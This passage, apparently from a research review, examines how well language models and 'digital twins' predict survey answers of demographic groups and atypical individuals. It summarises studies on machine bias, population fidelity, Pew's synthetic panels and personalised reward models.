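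Julien Boelaert and colleagues developed the rival account in 2025 and called it "machine bias". da Silva, Lukk and colleagues reproduce their analysis and describe its findings in *Population Fidelity* (2026). Boelaert and colleagues compared several models with answers from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, and found that the models' answers varied too little between demographic groups. When the model Mixtral-8x7B predicted how happy people would say they were, the typical distance between two groups was 0.033, compared with 0.115 between the real groups. The group that the models matched most closely also changed from question to question, with no consistent pattern.

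In their data, a group's distance from the model's average answer explained much of the variation in prediction error between groups, in some cases 93–95%. It mattered more than the group's demographic characteristics in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question. This is partly arithmetic, as it was with shrinkage, because errors follow distance from the average more closely when predictions vary less. The main finding is therefore that the predictions vary little, which largely explains the strong correlation.

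An invented example shows how the two accounts differ. Five groups have average positions of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and each group has the same average on two different questions. The model gives one answer for everybody.

| Average error for the group at | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers 3 to both questions | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Model answers 3 to one question and 5 to the other | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

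If the model's answer always falls on the same side of the middle, it predicts the groups on that side well and those on the other side badly every time. If its answer moves around, neither side does better overall, but the groups at both ends still have twice the average error of those between them. Atypical groups are predicted badly on either account, but the accounts differ in whether anyone can tell in advance whose answers the model will get wrong. Under machine bias, this requires knowing where the model's average answer to the particular question falls, as well as that someone is old or conservative. A developer would therefore have to test each model on each subject, and a model that usually predicts a person well could be badly wrong about them on one issue.

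### Measuring the differences between groups

Da Silva and colleagues examined whether too little variation was the whole problem. They used the same survey data, covering Australia, Germany, Mexico, Russia and the United States in three periods between 1995 and 2018. The questions were about happiness, left-right political position, attendance at religious services, and whether most people can be trusted. They grouped respondents by country, period, sex, age, education, employment and marital status into 687 *cells*, or 639 for the political question, with at least 20 respondents in each. The prompt imitated an interview in which the person had already answered the demographic questions, and the model supplied the final answer.

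They score three properties from 0 to 1:

- **Accuracy** = 1 − the average distance between the real and predicted answers of each cell.
- **Adaptability** = the smaller of A and 1/A, where A = (median distance between pairs of predicted cells) ÷ (median distance between pairs of real cells).
- **Structure** = the rank correlation between the predicted distances and the real distances over all pairs of cells, with negative values counted as zero.

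The overall score is

Population Fidelity Score = (accuracy × adaptability × structure)^(1/3)

The formula multiplies the three components, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. Adaptability falls by the same amount whether a model halves or doubles the real differences between groups. Structure measures whether the groups that differ most in reality also differ most in the predictions.

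The paper illustrates this with three groups whose answers average 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. Each predictor below exactly reproduces the combined answers of all three groups.

| What the predictor does | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every group the same answers | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exaggerates the differences | 0.93 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Swaps the answers of two groups | 0.93 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

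A pollster interested only in the national result could use any of these predictors. The third is worse than the first for a person in one of the swapped groups, because it confidently assigns her another group's views.

The researchers tested six openly available models, each as released and in two specially trained versions, plus OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and two sets of Mixtral answers. Counting each question and each way of reading the answers separately gave 164 combinations. Median accuracy was about 0.83 and median structure about 0.06. Structure was the lowest of the three scores in 159 combinations.

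The model's accuracy of 0.83 was lower than that of a baseline that ignores demographics. For this baseline, Da Silva and colleagues took the average distribution of real answers across all cells and predicted it for every cell. It scored between 0.848 and 0.915, depending on the question, and matched or beat the model in 157 of the 164 combinations. The model's error was typically about 56% larger than the baseline's, and in 52 combinations it was more than twice as large.

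The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the baseline uses the real survey results, which the models did not have. The baseline also can't be computed for a question that hasn't been surveyed. But where survey results exist, an operator who wants the smallest average error would usually do better to ignore both the language model and the person's demographics. This approach is close to the majority default and has the same drawback for the cells furthest from the average.

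The models' answers often varied too little, as Boelaert's group had reported. Among the 52 combinations that used released models other than Mixtral, 43 made groups look more alike than they are. The other nine, all on religious attendance or trust, exaggerated the differences, but only one had a structure correlation above 0.1. Making a model's answers vary more between groups therefore doesn't ensure that the differences match the real ones.

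Some of the shortfall in structure may come from the survey. The happiness data include 26,981 respondents, or about 39 per cell, and with samples that small some cells will look further apart than they are, so even a perfect predictor would score below 1. But sampling noise can't explain a median of 0.06, because some models did much better on the same data. GPT-5.6 Terra had an overall score of 0.726 on religious attendance, which it could not have reached with a structure score below about 0.46. The archived answers of a much older OpenAI model scored zero on that question. Terra also scored higher than the older model on happiness and trust, but lower on political position. In comparisons within particular demographic groups, Terra had better structure in 109 of 120 cases but better adaptability in only 25. Newer models may be getting better at telling which groups differ, but these two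 models differ in too many ways to identify the reason.

The scores for particular groups offer limited support for machine bias. Averaged over models and questions, accuracy ranged only from 0.761 to 0.786 across age groups and was highest for the oldest people. In the 2023 American results, by contrast, people over 65 fitted poorly with every model. Accuracy varied slightly more by country, from 0.749 for Mexico to 0.783 for the United States. These averages could hide large errors that affect one group on one question and another group on the next, which is what machine bias predicts. Students had the lowest overall fidelity of any group, at 0.171, though this figure is uncertain because it rests on only about 38 cells. Their accuracy was among the highest, at 0.794, because the models came close to the typical student's answers but rarely captured the differences among students.

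None of the four questions measures endorsement very directly. Happiness and religious attendance are facts about a person's life, so a wrong prediction about them is a false claim about the person, but hardly one about what that person would endorse.

### Training a model on one country's answers

Further training might make a model represent a population if prompting can't. Da Silva and colleagues tested CultureLLM, a method that trains a model on survey questions, each paired with a typical answer from one country. They made German and Mexican versions of six models and tested them on the four questions above, none of which appeared in the training data.

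On average, the training lowered the overall score, by 0.024 for the German versions and 0.014 for the Mexican ones. Within Mexico, the Mexican versions came 0.038 closer to the country's average answer on a scale from 0 to 1, but their overall score there fell by 0.010. The training had made the models' portrayal of Mexicans more uniform, with median adaptability within Mexico dropping from 0.616 to 0.421. In Germany it dropped from 0.754 to 0.496, and the models' full answers also moved further from the German average.

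The training method probably explains the loss of variety. Each training question comes with an answer derived from the country's combined responses, so the data don't distinguish a Mexican student from a Mexican pensioner. The Mexican training would look successful if only the national average were checked, but the model would represent an atypical Mexican no better than before and might do so worse.

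Results varied widely between models. German training raised one model's score for happiness within Germany by 0.371, and two of the six models improved on average under both kinds of training. The study covered only five countries and used English throughout, so training in German or Spanish might work better.

### Errors toward the ideological ends

In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) tested how well GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, predicts different groups' answers to 84 policy questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 American adults. They divided people into 20 groups by ideology (five levels), gender (two categories) and race (white and non-white), and asked the model what percentage of each group would choose each answer.

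The model predicted the average answers of moderates best. On a scale where the largest possible error is 1, its average error was 0.147. The researchers estimated how much larger the error was for each of the other ideological groups than for moderates, after adjusting for the other characteristics and the subject of the question.

| Group | Extra error in the average answer | Extra distance between whole distributions |
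|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.065 | 0.016 |
| Conservative | 0.046 | 0.015 |
| Liberal | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| Very liberal | 0.013 | −0.002 |

Errors in predicting the average answer grew toward both ends of the political spectrum, but the increase was about five times as large for very conservative people as for very liberal ones. When error was measured as the distance between the predicted and actual distributions of answers, predictions were no worse for very liberal people than for moderates. This pattern is compatible with both accounts of bias. A model that pulls its predictions toward its own average will be least accurate for people at the ends, and if that average tends to lie left of centre, its errors will be larger for conservatives. The estimates combine all 84 questions, so they don't show whether predictions for conservatives were the worst on most questions or very bad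 on a few.

Gender had no significant effect on any measure, and race affected only how much disagreement the model predicted within a group. But the category "non-white" combines people with very different views. A model could overestimate support for a policy among Black Americans and underestimate it among Asian Americans, and the two errors would partly cancel in these results.

Gong and colleagues also compared asking the model for percentages with having it answer 20 times as a single member of each group. Often all 20 answers were the same, even when the real group was divided. The requested percentages showed roughly the right amount of disagreement, slightly too much on average, and were closer to the real distribution than the repeated answers in 77% of cases. When a group was nearly unanimous, the repeated answers sometimes did better.

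The same model could therefore report that a group was divided and still give a single answer when it played one of the members. In that role, it came close to giving the group's majority answer for every member. An assistant that asked for the percentage instead could better judge when to check with its user. Gong and colleagues tested only one model, and its training data may have included summaries of the survey.

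### Flattening within a group

Multiple-choice answers can hide how much people in the same group differ. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson compared written answers instead in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They recruited 3,200 people across 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability, and asked questions such as what it is like to be a woman in American society today. They then told four models to speak from the perspective of each identity and collected 100 answers per question.

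The models' answers varied less than people's for nearly every identity, on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three. When asked about being non-binary, the models repeatedly mentioned the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored. Some non-binary participants, including one who uses both "he" and "they", described something more complicated.

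Wang and colleagues trace this to how developers train language models. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to the most likely next text, which favours common answers over rare ones. The simplest countermeasure is to raise the *temperature*, a setting that makes word choice more random. GPT-4's answers were too uniform at the default of 1.0 and turned into nonsense at 1.4. Even at 1.4, their wording was as varied as people's but their meaning was less varied.

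A second problem was that, for some groups, the models' answers resembled outsiders' impressions more than members' own views. Online text rarely states who wrote it, and a phrase such as "a blind person" may come from someone who isn't blind. So the researchers also asked people outside each group to answer as if they belonged to it, and checked whether the models' answers were closer to these imitations or to members' own answers. On the question about life in America, the models were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 of 24 for non-binary people and 23 of 24 for white people. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, its answer said that it could not fully see images of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues argue that such answers do harm by repeating a history in which others speak for marginalised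 people.

This error differs from the majority default because the answer the model attributes to a group may be one that few of its members would give, so the model can be wrong about even a typical member. Replacing the label "Black man" or "Black woman" with a name common in that group often brought the answers closer to what members wrote, but not all the way. The problem also depended on the task. When the models judged whether messages were offensive, the researchers found no such tilt toward outsiders' imitations, because neither people's identities nor the models' personas made much difference.

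All four models date from 2023. The authors expect the problems to last as long as developers train models to predict the most likely online text, but they make no claim about models trained in other ways.

### Do models hold information they fail to use?

A model might give the same answers for every group because it lacks information about how groups differ, or because it has the information but doesn't use it when answering. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, tried to distinguish these explanations by examining the internals of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The study covers 169 groups defined by pairs of traits, such as Asian and Hindu, or aged 18–29 and a Democrat.

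Robbani measured how differently each pair of groups of the same kind had answered Pew's questions, and how far apart the model's internal states were after it had read their descriptions. The correlation between the two resembles the structure score of da Silva and colleagues, with internal states in place of answers. Robbani calculated it for more than a thousand locations in the model, most of them *attention heads*, the small components that carry information from one word to another. The highest correlation, corrected for being picked from so many, was about 0.6 for groups defined by age and party or by education and income, but only 0.2 to 0.3 for race and religion. Some of the correlation comes from the wording of the descriptions, since people in income brackets with similar names also hold similar opinions, but in most cases a good part of it remained when Robbani controlled for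 wording.

The identity given in the prompt had little effect on the model's answers. Replacing it entirely changed the predictions by about 0.004, compared with a total error of about 0.37. In one case, two age groups differed by 11 percentage points in the survey, but swapping one for the other in the prompt changed the prediction by only 1.7 points. A version of the model trained to follow instructions was only a little more responsive.

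Robbani also tested whether the model used what it represented about a group by copying the activity of a whole layer of attention heads from one group's prompt into another's. If it did, the answer should have shifted toward the first group's real opinions. The only shift that clearly remained significant after statistical correction was for groups defined by race and ideology, which were among those whose differences the model represented least well. Representing a group well therefore did not guarantee that the model would use that information in its answers.

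Robbani trained a simple statistical predictor to estimate groups' survey answers from the model's internal states. Its predictions were between a fifth and a third closer to the survey than the model's own answers. But a baseline that ignored the group and averaged other groups' real answers to the same question was closer still. For groups defined by age and party, the baseline's average distance from the survey was 0.133, compared with 0.211 for the predictor.

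The predictor had mostly learned how people in general answer each question. When Robbani used it to rank the groups on a single question, the correlation with their true order was between 0.02 and 0.07, although survey noise would have allowed more than 0.8. The model's own answers did about as badly. The close match between internal states and real opinions appeared only when Robbani averaged over hundreds of questions. The model contained some information about which groups tend to think alike, but almost none about which group would say yes to a particular question, which is the information an assistant acting for someone needs. Robbani ran the causal tests on only one model, and a larger one might contain more detailed information.

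## Language models given a person's own answers

A model given only people's voting choices makes the same prediction about gun registration for every supporter of a party, including those who disagree with the party's position. If the model also has a dissenting voter's earlier answers about firearms, it might predict her view correctly. Digital twins use a person's own answers in this way. People who differ from their group should benefit most, because their answers reveal the difference. In tests so far, the benefit has been smaller than this reasoning suggests.

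### Twins with 500 answers each

Peng and colleagues ran 19 studies with 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to share a news article or apply for a particular job. They preregistered the studies, recording the outcomes and basic scoring in advance. The participants had earlier spent an average of 145 minutes answering more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. For each of 1,784 people, the researchers put these earlier answers into a prompt for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and asked it the same new questions the person had answered.

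To find out what the record contributed, they repeated the exercise with less information.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Predictions from the full record, which included hundreds of personal answers, were hardly more accurate than predictions from the demographic facts, and the difference was not statistically significant. The personal answers did help the model rank people by score, but the correlation was weak, at 0.197. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

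Other models did little better. The researchers tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 they had trained further on the participants' records. The highest correlation in any configuration was 0.232, from the original GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off.

The records may be part of the problem. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional machine-learning model separately for each new question, using the full records and the answers of up to 650 other participants. Its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, which were given nobody's answers to the new question, matched the correlation of a conventional model trained on about 180 people, but the accuracy of one trained on only about 75. So the language model extracted something useful, but 500 answers on personality and reasoning are of little help in predicting whether a person will share a particular article.

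### Why other tests look better

Park and colleagues built agents from two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 people. Peng and colleagues report that these agents scored 85% on the General Social Survey, after adjusting for the participants' consistency. The majority default scores about 75% on that scale. The two figures come from different versions of Park and colleagues' paper, so the comparison is rough, but the interviews seem to have added about ten percentage points to a prediction that uses no personal information. The best evidence that personal data can reduce the inequality is Park and colleagues' finding that interviews narrowed the gaps in accuracy between racial and ideological groups, compared with agents that had only a demographic description.

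The records in the 19 studies come from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 people. Its creators had reported an accuracy of 72%, or 88% after adjusting for consistency. The later result of 0.748 is slightly higher than 72% on the same kind of measure. It sounds much less encouraging because Peng and colleagues also tested a model that knew only demographics and found that it did about as well as the twins. The dataset's creators had not made that comparison.

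The tests also differ in how closely the earlier answers resemble the new questions. Someone who talks about her life for two hours may well mention her church or her politics, and the General Social Survey has questions about both. Peng and colleagues point out that nobody outside the project can check this overlap, because the interview data are not public. Overlap makes a test a poor measure of how well a model predicts answers to unfamiliar questions, although a working assistant should use anything relevant its user has already said.

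Kinzinger and Hartmann obtained stronger results from the Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running survey of German households. Their best configurations reached an accuracy of 78.8% and a correlation of 0.590 on questions held back from the model. They conclude that the number of earlier answers and the choice of model now limit twins more than the design of the data does. The scores are the best among many configurations, and the held-back questions came from the same survey as the answers in the prompt. Even so, the results suggest that a correlation of 0.2 is not a ceiling for every subject.

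### What a higher correlation does for an atypical person

The shrinkage formula from the discussion of medical predictors can be used to estimate how much a better twin would help. If a predictor minimises squared error and people's positions follow a bell curve, the weight w that it gives to personal information equals the square of the correlation between its predictions and people's true positions. A correlation of 0.20 gives a weight of only 0.04.

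| Correlation | Weight | Average prediction for someone at 5 | Average prediction for someone at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.04 | 4.04 | 4.12 |
| 0.59 | 0.35 | 4.35 | 5.04 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 4.81 | 6.43 |

At 0.20, the person at 7 gets almost the same prediction as everybody else. At 0.59, her prediction is still about two points too low. Better information reduces everyone's error, and hers falls by the most points, but her average shortfall is still three times that of the person at 5 in every row. Personal data of realistic quality would therefore reduce the inequality but not remove it.

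The twins don't follow this formula exactly, but their answers had a smaller standard deviation than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues treat this as a distortion and propose the human spread as a target for future twins. But the best predictor with a correlation of 0.20 would have only a fifth of the human spread, because it has so little information to tell people apart. A developer could match the human spread by adding random noise, and that would make the predictions worse for nearly everyone.

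### Whom the twins fit best

Peng and colleagues also asked whether their twins were more accurate for some participants than others. They calculated each participant's average accuracy over all the outcomes, then trained a model to predict that accuracy from the person's answers to the 14 demographic questions. They changed one characteristic at a time in this model to estimate its effect on accuracy.

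Twins tended to be more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for people with moderate political views and religious attendance than for those at either end. Accuracy therefore remained unequal even with 500 personal answers. This analysis was exploratory. The preregistration covered only the outcomes and the basic scoring, and the researchers looked for distortions after the overall results had disappointed them. The pattern is plausible, but another team should confirm it on new data.

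The researchers think some groups may have been better represented in the language model's training text. For moderates, shrinkage toward the average is a simpler explanation.

The twins' tendency to make fewer mistakes than people may be a separate cause of the education gap. On questions with a correct answer, such as those about fees and surcharges, the twins tended to display perfect knowledge. They also chose answers that reflected stronger quantitative reasoning than people showed. If participants with less education made more mistakes of this kind, the twins would predict their answers less accurately even if the training text had represented everyone equally. Less consistent answers from these participants could also explain part of the gap, because these accuracy scores did not adjust for consistency.

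Nobody checked whether participants would adopt the twins' answers after learning the relevant facts. Until someone does, a better-informed twin's answers count as false imputations like any others, rather than as predictions of what the person would endorse on reflection.

The twins' answers were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than those of the people they represented, and rated targeted online advertising as less intrusive. An assistant that relied on such a twin to decide whether to share its user's data would probably make more false endorsements than missed ones, mostly harming users who care a lot about privacy.

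### Whose information does the twin use?

A twin might fit poorly because it relies on the demographic label in its prompt and makes little use of the person's own answers. Peng and colleagues found some support for this. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed by an average of 0.132 from those of a model given only the person's demographics, and by 0.252 from the person's actual answers. This evidence is suggestive at best, because two sets of predictions from one model will share that model's tendencies, and people's answers contain noise that no predictor could reproduce.

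Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, devised a more direct test by giving models the wrong person's profile. They used two American surveys, one on economic inequality with 1,000 respondents and one on national identity with 1,513. They ran eleven openly available language models on both surveys, and three commercial ones on the first. The test had four steps:

1. The model received eight of a respondent's earlier answers and predicted her answer to another question.
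2. It made the prediction again with her demographic profile added. The profile had 15 fields, including age, income, religion and race.
3. It made the prediction a third time with her own eight answers but a randomly chosen respondent's profile.
4. The researchers sorted the predictions from step 3 into groups in two ways, by the respondents' real characteristics and by the characteristics in the swapped profiles.

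They then counted how many real differences between groups appeared in the predictions. A difference counted as real if two groups were at least five percentage points apart in the survey and the gap was statistically reliable. A model reproduced the difference if its predictions showed a gap in the same direction that met the same standard. The table gives the result for the median of the eleven open models on the inequality survey.

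| What the model received | Sorted by | Real differences reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Her answers only | Real characteristics | 22.6% |
| Her answers and her own profile | Real characteristics | 41.8% |
| Her answers and another person's profile | Real characteristics | 11.6% |
| Her answers and another person's profile | Characteristics in the profile | 36% |

Adding a person's own profile nearly doubled the share of group differences that the models reproduced, but most of those differences came from the profile rather than the person. When the researchers replaced each person's profile with a randomly assigned one, the differences between the real groups mostly disappeared, and they reappeared between the groups named in the prompts. As a check, the researchers sorted the predictions made from answers alone by the same random profiles, and only about 1% of the differences appeared.

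In the survey, for example, people earning $100,000 or more were 45 percentage points more likely to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account than people earning $30,000 to $50,000. In the swapped predictions, the gap was 51 points when the researchers grouped people by the income in the prompt and 2 points when they grouped them by real income.

Some of this error is reasonable, because any predictor that relies on a profile will make mistakes when the profile is false, and a wealthy person's profile is good evidence that someone owns stocks. But the eight genuine answers did worryingly little to correct it. A real person with a high income and no investments is in a similar position to a respondent with a swapped profile, because her answers may conflict with what her profile suggests. If the model relies on the profile, it will make wrong predictions about her even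 though her answers could have prevented them.

The profile also helped individual predictions only slightly, improving the Brier score by 3% on one survey and 1% on the other for the median model. Peng and colleagues found that, conversely, personal answers add little accuracy once a model has the demographics. Both results can be true if answers and demographics give a language model largely the same information about a person.

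### Differences that shrink or change direction

Even when given each person's own profile, the median model predicted differences between groups that were only about a fifth of their true size. For example, Black respondents were 20 percentage points less likely than white respondents to say that reducing economic inequality should not be a federal priority, but seven of the eleven models predicted rates for the two groups that were within five points of each other.

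The models reproduced differences in people's circumstances much better than differences in their attitudes. Wang, Shan and Ku divided the questions on inequality by wording, a division they describe as exploratory. The median model reproduced 76% of the differences in matters such as savings and debts, but only 22% of those in matters such as what the government should do. Attitudes are closer to endorsement than circumstances are, so a developer who checked a twin mainly on facts about people's lives would overestimate how well it predicts what they approve of.

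The models sometimes predicted a difference between groups in the wrong direction. This happened in about one in nine of the cases where they found a clear difference, across all characteristics. The share was about a quarter for religious affiliation on the inequality survey and almost half for ethnic origin on the national identity survey. For example, Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate income in retirement, but seven of the eleven models predicted that atheists would be more likely to say so.

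As with the swapped groups in the earlier example, reversing a difference between groups can harm an individual more than flattening it. A typical Catholic would have been better off here if the model had not been given her religion. Disclosing it also reduces her privacy. European data protection law treats religious belief and ethnic origin as especially sensitive, and the people who disclosed the most sensitive information got some of the worst predictions. In the public data for the inequality survey, four demographic fields combined with the eight answers singled out 90% of respondents.

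### The same information in a simple statistical model

These failures could mean that eight answers and a profile do not contain enough information. To test this, Wang, Shan and Ku gave the same inputs to a standard regression model. They fitted it separately for each question on some respondents' answers and tested it only on other respondents.

| With the person's own profile | Median language model | Statistical model |
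|---|---|---|
| Real differences missed | 55% | 19% |
| Size of differences, inequality survey (1 = true size) | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Size of differences, national identity survey (1 = true size) | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Differences in circumstances reproduced | 76% | 92% |
| Differences in attitudes reproduced | 22% | 77% |

The language models failed to use information contained in the answers they were given. Black and white respondents differed by 20 points on the priority of reducing inequality. Most language models predicted almost no gap, while the regression predicted one of 17 points. Six of the eleven language models also wrongly predicted that people of Mexican origin would be less likely than people of English origin to consider American ancestry important for being truly American. The regression did not reverse any differences of this kind.

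When the researchers removed religion from the profile, the share of differences between religious groups that the median language model reproduced fell from 23% to 13%. The regression still reproduced half of these differences, using only the remaining profile fields and the eight answers. People's other answers evidently reflect their religious outlook, and the regression had learned that relationship from real respondents.

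Much of the error in portraying groups is therefore avoidable, at least for questions that several hundred people have already answered. The regression needs other people's answers to the same question, which an assistant won't have for an unusual request. A language model can attempt a prediction without them. But many requests are routine, and a company whose assistant often has to decide whether to share a phone number could ask a sample of its users, fit a simple model to their answers, and check the language model's predictions against it.

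Errors about individuals may be harder to avoid than errors about groups. The regression's large advantage over the language models was in comparing groups and estimating the whole sample's views. Given only the earlier answers, its estimates for the whole sample were off by about 2 points, while the language models' were off by 22 to 51. Adding the profile only slightly improved either method's predictions for individuals. The conventional model that Peng and colleagues trained also had limited accuracy, with a correlation below 0.29. A better method could stop a twin from reversing Catholics' overall view on pensions but still leave it wrong about many individual Catholics.

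Larger language models have narrowed the gap with the regression, which reproduced 82% of the real differences on the inequality survey. In each of five open model families, the larger version reproduced between 6 and 18 percentage points more of these differences than the smaller one. The best open and commercial models reproduced about 60%. The commercial models included the recent GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5. Even among the larger open models, four of the five reversed more differences with the profile than without it.

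### Pew's twins of its own panelists

Pew Research Center has run the most realistic test on political opinion, because it built twins of people who were answering its surveys at about the same time. Its *Methodology* (2026) describes three surveys from the first half of 2026, with 3,398 to 6,700 panelists in each comparison. Each twin received a long demographic profile, including how the person voted in 2022 and 2024, and 71 of the person's answers from a 2025 survey of political values. The twin then answered the new questionnaire one question at a time.

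Two features of the design may have made the twins more stereotyped. Pew had GPT-5.1 write an "expert reflection" on each person, which made inferences beyond what the person had said. In one example, GPT-5.1 used a person's age, degree and internet use to infer which news sources she probably saw. Such inferences tend to describe what is typical of similar people. Pew also added each of the twin's answers to the prompt for the next question. This was meant to keep the twin's answers consistent with each other, but it doesn't necessarily keep them consistent with the person's, because a wrong early answer becomes part of the evidence for later ones.

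*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins' results differed from the real ones by an average of 12 percentage points over nearly 300 questions. In a companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), the average error was larger for Republicans (16.1 points) than for Democrats (13.6), and larger for Black adults (15.1) than for white adults (12.5). Survey results for smaller groups are noisier, which inflates their apparent error, but a few points of sampling noise would add much less than the 2.6-point gap between Black and white adults. Republicans are a large group, so the larger errors were not limited to small groups.

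These errors are in group totals, but we can still use the totals to calculate the minimum number of people whose twins answered differently from them. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) compares people's approval of President Trump in April 2026 with their twins' approval. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 69% approved, but 88% of their twins did. So 31 in every 100 people did not approve, compared with only 12 in every 100 twins. Even if all 12 of those twins belonged to people who did not approve, at least 19 of the 31 people who broke with their party (61%) had a twin that approved.

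For Democrats, the totals were close, at 5% for people and 8% for twins. Timing partly explains the difference between the parties. Republican approval had fallen since early 2025, and Pew found that the twins often missed recent changes, particularly those after the model's training data ended. A Republican who had recently changed her mind was atypical in her party, and her 71 earlier answers were out of date, though they may have described her accurately when she gave them.

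The twins missed some uncommon views altogether. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that 47% of the questions had at least one answer that no twin gave. This never happened among the real respondents. 9% of adults said that "a good role model" described Trump very well, but none of the twins did. Even without matching individuals, we can tell that every person who gave that answer must have had a twin that gave a different one. The same problem affected ordinary facts about people's lives. About 13% of adults had visited ten or more foreign countries, compared with 1% of twins.

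Pew found that its twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups, whereas Wang, Shan and Ku found that models shrink them. The way the researchers collected the answers may explain much of this. Wang, Shan and Ku averaged the probabilities that a model gave to each option, while Pew took a single answer from each twin. If a model gives every Democrat a 55% chance of agreeing with something and every Republican a 45% chance, the averages are 10 points apart. But if each twin gives its more likely answer, all the Democrats agree and all the Republicans disagree, so the gap becomes 100 points. Language models often do roughly this, as GPT-4o-mini did in the test by Gong and colleagues. A model can therefore understate group differences in its probabilities and exaggerate them in its answers, and in both cases its predictions are worse for a person who disagrees with her group.

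Pew also built two sets of twins for the same 6,700 people, one with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and one with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Their average errors were similar, at 13.3 and 11.4 points. But the two sets did well on almost entirely different questions (*How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model*, Pew Research Center, 2026).

| Statement | U.S. adults | Opus twins | GPT twins |
|---|---|---|---|
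| Dissatisfied with the way things are going in the country | 69% | 70% | 100% |
| There are clear solutions to most big issues | 56% | 25% | 57% |

The GPT twins misread every person who was not dissatisfied with the country. The Opus twins came close to the right total on that question, but on the question about solutions they misread at least 31 of every 56 people who thought there were clear ones. Pew found no subject on which either model was reliably better. This fits the account of machine bias, in which the people a model misreads change from question to question. Someone who is satisfied with the country and optimistic about its problems could have either view misread, depending on which company's model her assistant uses.

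## Reward models trained on the choices of many users

Companies that build chatbots collect people's choices between pairs of responses and train a reward model on many thousands of these choices to score new responses. They then use the scores to adjust the chatbot or to pick the best of several draft responses. If the scores reflect only common preferences, people with uncommon preferences get responses chosen to suit other people.

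### How a shared score settles on the majority's choice

The usual training method relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the scores of two responses into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(d) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1.39 gives 80%. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the average, over all recorded choices, of

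loss = −ln σ(score of the chosen response − score of the rejected response)

The loss is small when the chosen response already has a clear lead and large when the rejected one does.

Suppose 80% of users prefer response A, 20% prefer response B, and the model has no information about who is who. If d is A's lead, the average loss is

0.8 × [−ln σ(d)] + 0.2 × [−ln σ(−d)]

The slope of the loss is σ(d) − 0.8, so the loss is smallest when σ(d) = 0.8, which means d = ln 4, or about 1.39. The trained model is calibrated, since it gives an 80% chance that a user will choose A. But it scores A higher for every user, so a chatbot that picks the higher-scoring response will also give A to the 20% who prefer B. Unlike the predictor in the earlier example with a cue, which had some personal information and ignored it, this model has no personal information to use.

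A system that always picks the response most users prefer makes the same choice whether the majority is narrow or large. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 51–49 split, in which 49% of users always get the response they like less.

### Adding information about the user

A *personalised reward model* receives something about the user along with the request and the response. This may be an identifier, for which the model learns a set of numbers describing that person, or a sample of her earlier choices. In the version that Barreto and colleagues propose, the model learns features of responses that all users share, and each user has her own weights:

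score for a user = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

If one feature were length, someone who likes long answers would have a positive weight on it and someone who likes short ones a negative weight, so the model could rank the same two responses in opposite orders for them. In tests with simulated users, the model adapted to a new user from as few as 30 choices.

Personalisation allows a model to represent an uncommon preference, but the model may not learn it in training. The loss is an average over everyone's choices, so a preference held by 5% of users affects about 5% of the training data. The model has to use that small share to learn both what the preference is and how to recognise the people who hold it. The shared features are also likely to reflect what most users care about. When Barreto and colleagues learned the features without distinguishing between users and then fitted personal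 weights, the model was about as accurate as one with no personalisation, which suggests that the features had missed what people disagreed about.

### Large gaps among simulated users

*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse reward models do for people with uncommon preferences. It defines a minority by its choices, not its demographics, which matches how this report uses "atypical". The table compares an ordinary reward model with three personalised ones. VPL and GPO infer a user's preferences from earlier choices, while P-RLHF learns a set of numbers for each user ID. Guessing would score 50%.

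| Accuracy | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |

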